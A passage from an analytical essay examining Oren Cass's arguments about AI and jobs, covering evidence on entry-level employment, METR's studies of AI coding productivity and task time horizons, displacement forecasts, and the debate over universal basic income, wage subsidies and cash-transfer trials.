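Cass blames colleges for much of graduates' trouble and says it began at least five years before he wrote. Education accounts for some of the gap, so this may be part of the explanation, but it does not explain why the shortfall is concentrated where people use AI as a substitute for their own work. The national effect is still small. Fort Worth Inc. reported a Dallas Fed estimate that if every missing job had added one unemployed person, the overall unemployment rate would have risen by only about 0.1 percentage points since late 2022.

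Cass noted that employment across the software industry, measured as software publishing and computer systems design, was less than 2% below its 2022 peak and 15% above its level five years earlier. Later figures are somewhat worse. Dallas Express reported a Dallas Fed analysis in which jobs in computer systems design and related services had fallen 5% since the fall of 2022, while total American employment had grown 2.5%.

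The Dallas Fed found that wages in the tenth of industries most exposed to AI had grown by 8.5% over that period, slightly more than the national average of 7.5%. Its later analysis of job advertisements found that firms more exposed to AI had cut their postings by 5% to 6% by mid-2024 and by 8% to 9% by early 2026. One would expect both rising pay and reduced recruitment if AI made experienced workers more valuable and beginners easier to do without.

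### What AI can do and what employers do with it

Cass's last piece of evidence is the most out of date. In early 2025, METR asked 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 tasks from their own open-source projects, and randomly decided whether they could use AI for each task. The programmers expected AI to save time, but tasks took 19% longer when it was allowed, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

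METR (2026) describes a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer AI tools, 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. AI cut the time per task by about 18% for the ten programmers who had been in the first trial and by about 4% for the newcomers, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR thinks the real savings were probably larger, because some AI enthusiasts refused to take part and 30% to 50% of the participants didn't submit tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

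People's own estimates are much higher. In a May 2026 survey by METR (2026), respondents typically thought AI made them three times as fast. METR's staff, who know how wrong such impressions have been, gave the lowest estimates of the value AI added to their work.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which participants could not choose their task. Everyone had eight hours to make the same AI training script run faster. People using Anthropic's Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using the older Opus 4.6 did in eight, so they worked roughly 1.8 times as fast. Because both groups had AI, the result shows how quickly the tools are improving, not how much time they save over working without AI. Even so, the 2025 slowdown is no longer a sound description of AI coding tools.

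METR's measurements of what AI can do without a person have risen even faster. The time horizon, which Cass discussed with METR's president, is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* puts it at around 2 hours and 17 minutes for GPT-5, which METR measured in August 2025. By May 2026, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. METR's original data showed the horizon doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and electricity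 never improved nearly that fast.

An eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can do a day of an employee's job. METR explains that the human times come from people who are new to the project, as a freelancer would be, and that the tasks are mostly software problems with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Most jobs involve working with other people and pursuing goals that no program can score. Models did much worse when METR tested their judgment by having them design new tests of AI ability. METR's staff considered none of these tests useful, Newsroom America reported.

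In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared projections from such benchmarks with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The projected length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time was 33 times the length OpenAI recorded in its own work and 41 times the length Google recorded. The gap is probably larger at businesses that don't build AI, such as an insurance office. In the business surveys that Eckhardt and Goldschlag cite, about 95% of firms said AI had no net effect on how many people they employed.

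This supports Cass's view that employers lag far behind the technology. But employers can catch up, and because models are improving so quickly, firms that adopt AI late will start with a much more capable version than early adopters did.

### Displacement without a boom

Cass concedes that technology might threaten workers if economic growth reached 10% a year, a figure that comes from Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Nadella has argued that people should stop debating definitions of artificial general intelligence and watch the economy, because computers that had surpassed human abilities would produce growth that fast. Cass agrees that this would be far beyond all human experience. After 25 years at that rate, nine people could produce what 100 produce today.

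Nadella proposed this as a test of AI's abilities, but it is a poor way to detect job losses. Acemoğlu and Johnson describe "so-so automation", which replaces workers but saves little. At a self-checkout, customers do the scanning, so the store needs fewer cashiers. But nobody has become much more productive, so there is little new income to create jobs elsewhere. An economy with many such machines could lose a lot of jobs while growing slowly. By Cass's reasoning, this should worry him more than a boom, since he thinks too little output growth has hurt workers.

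Forecasts of displacement vary widely. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate roughly half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. The investment bank Goldman Sachs expects much slower displacement. In its central forecast, as summarized by AEI, firms adopt AI over about a decade, 6% to 7% of jobs disappear, and unemployment rises by a little over half a percentage point at its peak, or about one million people. Since 6% to 7% of American jobs is around ten million, Goldman assumes that most people who lose their jobs find other work fairly quickly.

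The Stanford figures allow a rough check of Amodei's forecast. The shortfall among young workers in exposed jobs widened by four percentage points in the 11 months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, the end of Amodei's five-year period. That would be a substantial effect, though less than half. The figure covers only one age group and is measured against peers in other occupations.

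## Basic income: the value of paid work and the results of cash trials

A universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone with no work requirement or means test, is a popular answer in Silicon Valley to the possibility that AI will put large numbers of people out of work. Cass has opposed the idea for at least ten years. He has no known essay on it since 2023, so his case comes from older texts, mainly *Why a Universal Basic Income Is a Terrible Idea* (National Review, June 2016).

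### Why Cass rejects it

Cass would reject a basic income on principle even if governments could afford one. He writes that people who provide for themselves and their families know they are doing something necessary, and that this gives meaning even to a dull job. With a guaranteed check, work would become something people did "for enjoyment, or to afford nicer things". Cass thinks that someone who supports a family by driving a truck back and forth across America for 20 years deserves admiration, while the venture capitalist Albert Wenger had said that such a career was a bad use of a human. He also thinks that people who call such jobs dead ends take away the respect that made the jobs worth doing.

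This argument depends on jobs being available. Cass defends the rule that anyone able to work should work. If AI left millions of people unable to find a job, neighbors who still held that rule would look down on them for something they could not help.

He also worries about families and the young. He cites *Coming Apart*, in which Charles Murray found that the share of working-class white households with a full-time worker fell from 81% in 1960 to 53% in 2010. The share of lower-class white children living with both biological parents when their mother turned 40 fell from more than 95% to barely 30%. Cass thinks that a job gives people structure and social contact, and that children learn responsibility from parents who work. He also sees a low-wage job as the first step toward better ones, and expects fewer young people to take one if they and all their friends get a monthly check. Cass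 calls basic income an "explosive charge" planted at the weakest points in society's foundation, in a passage that Kling quotes in *Oren Cass' Working Hypothesis*.

Murray's figures show that work and marriage declined together, but they don't show that government benefits caused either decline. Cass's evidence against benefits is that safety-net spending rose eightfold over 40 years while these communities got worse. In *Basic Income Won't Fix America's Social Divide*, in The Washington Post, he saw little evidence that economic troubles were responsible. He now blames trade and the loss of factory work far more, and if he is right, benefits deserve less of the blame.

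Cass borrows an argument about cost from the economist Kevin Milligan. Supporters want a payment that is enough to live on, that everyone keeps however much they earn, and that is funded by scrapping existing welfare programs. A government can manage any two of these but not all three, because today's programs spend that much only on the poor. Murray, for example, proposed paying every adult over 21 $13,000 a year, funded by abolishing Medicare, Medicaid, Social Security and all anti-poverty programs. A single mother of two would have $10,000 left after buying the health insurance the plan requires, compared with a poverty line of $20,160 for her family.

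Cass thought a basic income would cost two to three times as much as the $1 trillion safety net. In 2026 Ryan Bourne of the Cato Institute told Semafor that giving every American $1,000 a month would cost $3.7 trillion a year, or half the federal budget. For 340 million people, the total would be about $4.1 trillion. The net cost would be lower, because well-off households would pay much of the money back in higher taxes. But those taxes would reduce the reward for working, a problem supporters say a basic income avoids.

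Finally, Cass denied that jobs were vanishing. He wrote that the United States had gained a net 80 million jobs since the 1960s, when computers began to arrive, and that over 25 million of those gains came after the internet caught on in the 1990s. He thought undermining work because it "might hypothetically someday end" would be self-sabotage. His claim about jobs is factual, so new evidence could overturn it, unlike his view of what work means to people. The payroll data on young workers already make the claim less secure than it was in 2016.

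### The wage subsidy

Cass would rather spend the money on wages. In *The Wage Subsidy* (2015), a brief for the Manhattan Institute, he presented his plan as a better way to help the poor than the minimum wage or the Earned Income Tax Credit, a tax refund for low earners. He argues in *The Case for the Wage Subsidy* that nothing in economic theory guarantees enough jobs that can support a family, so governments should step in where the labor market falls short. The formula is simple:

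payment per hour = share × (target wage − market wage)

Cass proposes that the government pay half the gap between a worker's wage and a target, which he suggests setting at $15 an hour. The Center for Freedom and Prosperity quotes his example of a worker who won't accept less than $12 an hour but whose work is worth only $9 to an employer. The job doesn't exist without a subsidy, but if the government adds $3, half of the $6 gap, the employer can pay $9 and the worker gets $12. The subsidy comes to about $6,000 over a full-time year.

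| Market wage | Subsidy per hour | Worker receives per hour | Public cost of a full-time year |
|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $0 | $15 | $0 |
| $9 | $3 | $12 | $6,000 |
| $5 | $5 | $10 | $10,000 |
| $2 | $6.50 | $8.50 | $13,000 |
| No job | $0 | $0 | $0 |

If AI pushed down market wages, the government would make up half of any loss below the target. For a worker earning $2 an hour, it would pay $13,000 a year, as much as Murray's basic income, for work worth $4,000 to the employer. Such jobs could exist only if lawmakers also cut the minimum wage. Employers would also have a new reason to lower pay, since a cut from $9 to $8 an hour would cost the worker only 50 cents. Cass's measures to make labor scarce would help prevent that.

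The government pays the subsidy for each hour worked, so a person with no job gets nothing. The subsidy can bring people back to work only as long as an employer will pay something for their work. Cass expects high-end knowledge workers to fare worse with AI than blue-collar workers, but a programmer who loses a job at $60 an hour and finds one at $25 would get no subsidy, because both wages are above the target.

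The Economic Innovation Group's *Wage Subsidy* (2025) proposes a more generous subsidy, which would cover 80% of the gap between a worker's hourly wage and a target tied to the median. If the median were $20, the target would be $16, and the worker on $9 would receive another $5.60. This subsidy would not help the programmer either.

Wage insurance pays part of the difference between a displaced worker's old wage and the new one. If a programmer's wage fell from $60 an hour to $25, a plan that covered half the difference would add $17.50 an hour. The worker must still find another job to receive it. In the 2025 American Compass discussion, Sigelman suggested that long-term wage insurance might work better than unemployment insurance, but he admitted that it had no track record.

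### What happened when people got cash

The most thorough American trial of unconditional cash grew out of concern about AI. Elizabeth Rhodes, the project's leader, told Onello in *Can Unconditional Cash Transfers Help Reduce Poverty?* that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, originally wanted ways to soften AI-related job losses. Altman and OpenAI contributed more than $24 million, but The 19th (2024) reported that the research group, OpenResearch, operates independently of both.

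*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Illinois and Texas, whose household incomes averaged about $30,000. Starting in November 2020, 1,000 randomly chosen participants received $1,000 a month for three years, and the other 2,000 received $50 a month. Response rates to the main surveys stayed above 95%.

The larger payments reduced the share of people with a job by 4.1 percentage points, according to the January 2026 revision (the 2024 version estimated 2 points). The new estimate combines surveys, which showed a drop of 2.3 points, with employers' reports to state agencies, which showed a drop of 6.6 points but miss some contract and gig work. Recipients worked one to two hours less a week, and their partners cut back by about as much. For each dollar received, the household's other income fell by about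 28 cents. Recipients spent the extra time mostly on leisure. They did not find better jobs, and they were happier than the control group only in the first year.

Cash discouraged work, as Cass had predicted, but most people who would have worked without it still did. About 59 in 100 recipients had jobs, compared with 63 in 100 in the control group. Young people seemed to cut back on work more, as Cass would expect, but that comparison was exploratory, and some people in their 20s may have been studying. Vivalt and colleagues found no net change in marriage or divorce.

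Evidence from other trials is easy to quote selectively. Landry (2024) collected three headlines about a single study. One described cash as harmful, one as critical for families and one as unproven. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, an AEI paper by Corinth and Mayhew (2026), counts 122 American pilots since 2017. In the 30 randomized trials with employment results, cash raised employment by an average of 0.8 percentage points, but results ranged from a fall of 19 points to a rise of 20. Much of that spread is probably noise, since half of these trials paid 151 people or fewer. In the four that paid at least 500 people, cash lowered employment by an average of 3.2 points. The large trials deserve more weight, though the largest, in Los Angeles, lost track of 55% of its sample.

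Advocates read the evidence differently. The Economic Security Project's *Cash Works. So Do Its Recipients* (2026) reviewed more than 40 pilots and concluded that cash strengthens employment, citing, among other evidence, a substantial rise in full-time work in nearly 60% of programs. But the review combines randomized trials with weaker designs and participants' own accounts. Many of the pilots also took place after the pandemic, when a lot of people were going back to work anyway.

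The closest trial to Cass's own idea is Paycheck Plus, which offered low-paid adults without dependent children a bigger tax credit if they worked. Vivalt and colleagues report that the program raised employment in New York by 2 to 3 percentage points in its second and third years. In Atlanta the rise was about one point and not statistically significant, and earnings did not change significantly in either city. These results support Cass's belief that it matters whether the money depends on work, but the employment gain was small.

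No temporary trial can show how people would live on a basic income after AI had displaced millions of workers. The participants in Illinois and Texas knew their money would stop after three years, so giving up a career was risky, and they looked harder for work in the final year. Jobs were available, and pay for low-wage workers was rising quickly. The $1,000 came on top of whatever they could earn, whereas after mass displacement the check would have to replace a wage. The 1,000 people, scattered over 19 counties, were also too few to change what employers pay or what neighbors think of someone who doesn't work.

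Cass made the point about neighbors in 2016, when he wrote that a test group enjoys the cash without suffering the damage to social norms. He is right that a pilot would miss such damage, but this makes his prediction very hard to test. Norms might change in ways he would welcome, such as greater respect for unpaid care.

### The debate in 2026

On April 17, Elon Musk called for a "universal HIGH INCOME" paid by federal check, in a post reproduced in Reason's *Elon Musk's Mistaken Call for a 'Universal High Income'* (2026). He argued that the checks would not cause inflation, because AI and robots would make the supply of goods grow far faster than the money supply. Altman endorses a similar concept, according to Semafor. Reason's writer agreed that AI would push prices down but still thought the policy unwise. Musk's argument requires an enormous rise in output, but American productivity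 is growing by about 2% a year.

Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who was running for Congress as a Democrat, made a more careful case to Semafor. He called direct payments an "insurance policy" because AI executives say they want to replace human labor and might succeed. His "AI Dividend" would start automatically when the economy met preset conditions. Government stakes in the leading AI companies and a tax on AI use would fund it. Bores wants to pass it now because he thinks the money would be harder to recover once a few companies had captured it.

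Bores's plan avoids much of Cass's criticism because nobody gets a check unless jobs vanish, so the government doesn't tell people with good prospects that work is optional. Bourne's complaint that debating an unaffordable program for an "apocalypse we haven't yet seen" is fruitless also has less force against payments that start only after a trigger is met. But the trigger would be hard to write. The shortfall in jobs for young workers has barely affected the national unemployment rate, so a trigger based on that rate would have missed it.

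Other supporters want to start sooner. The Basic Income Earth Network's *AI Is Speeding Up the Deadline for Basic Income* (2026) argues that the case for basic income never depended on work disappearing, but that AI is changing the labor market faster than welfare states can handle. It cites the 97,006 job cuts American employers announced in May, of which they attributed 38,579 to AI. That is a small number in a workforce of about 160 million, and a company may prefer to blame AI for cuts caused by weak sales.

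In the American Compass discussion, where Cass mainly asked the questions, Clark said that governments might want to tax automation or subsidize the people it displaced if AI came to earn enormous returns with almost no human involvement. Griswold rejected the idea of a post-work society, saying "Work will always matter." He did not see how taxing the winners to compensate the losers could work, because it doesn't account for what productive work does for people's dignity and for civic health.

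The subject came up again on May 29, 2026, in Cass's podcast panel on the Pope's encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*. The description of American Compass' *Magnifica Humanitas with Chris Griswold, Leah Sargeant, and Max Bodach* (2026) lists the Pope's "surprisingly strong takedown of universal basic income" among the topics, but does not attribute that judgment to Cass. The Berggruen Institute's *Pope Leo* emphasizes the encyclical's warning that technology controlled by a few widens the gap between the included and the excluded. The two readings are compatible, since someone can want people to share AI's wealth without wanting it paid out as a monthly check.

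Some on the left also prefer work to checks. Casar, a Democratic congressman, would tax AI providers and spend the money on creating jobs for the unemployed. Democracy Journal's *An Economic Dignity Compact for the AI Age* likewise rejects basic income and calls for new jobs where AI eliminates old ones. Public jobs would help people whom a wage subsidy cannot reach because no private employer will hire them. But by Cass's standards the work would have to be useful, such as looking after elderly neighbors. An invented task would give someone a wage and a schedule but little of the standing that Cass thinks a job provides.
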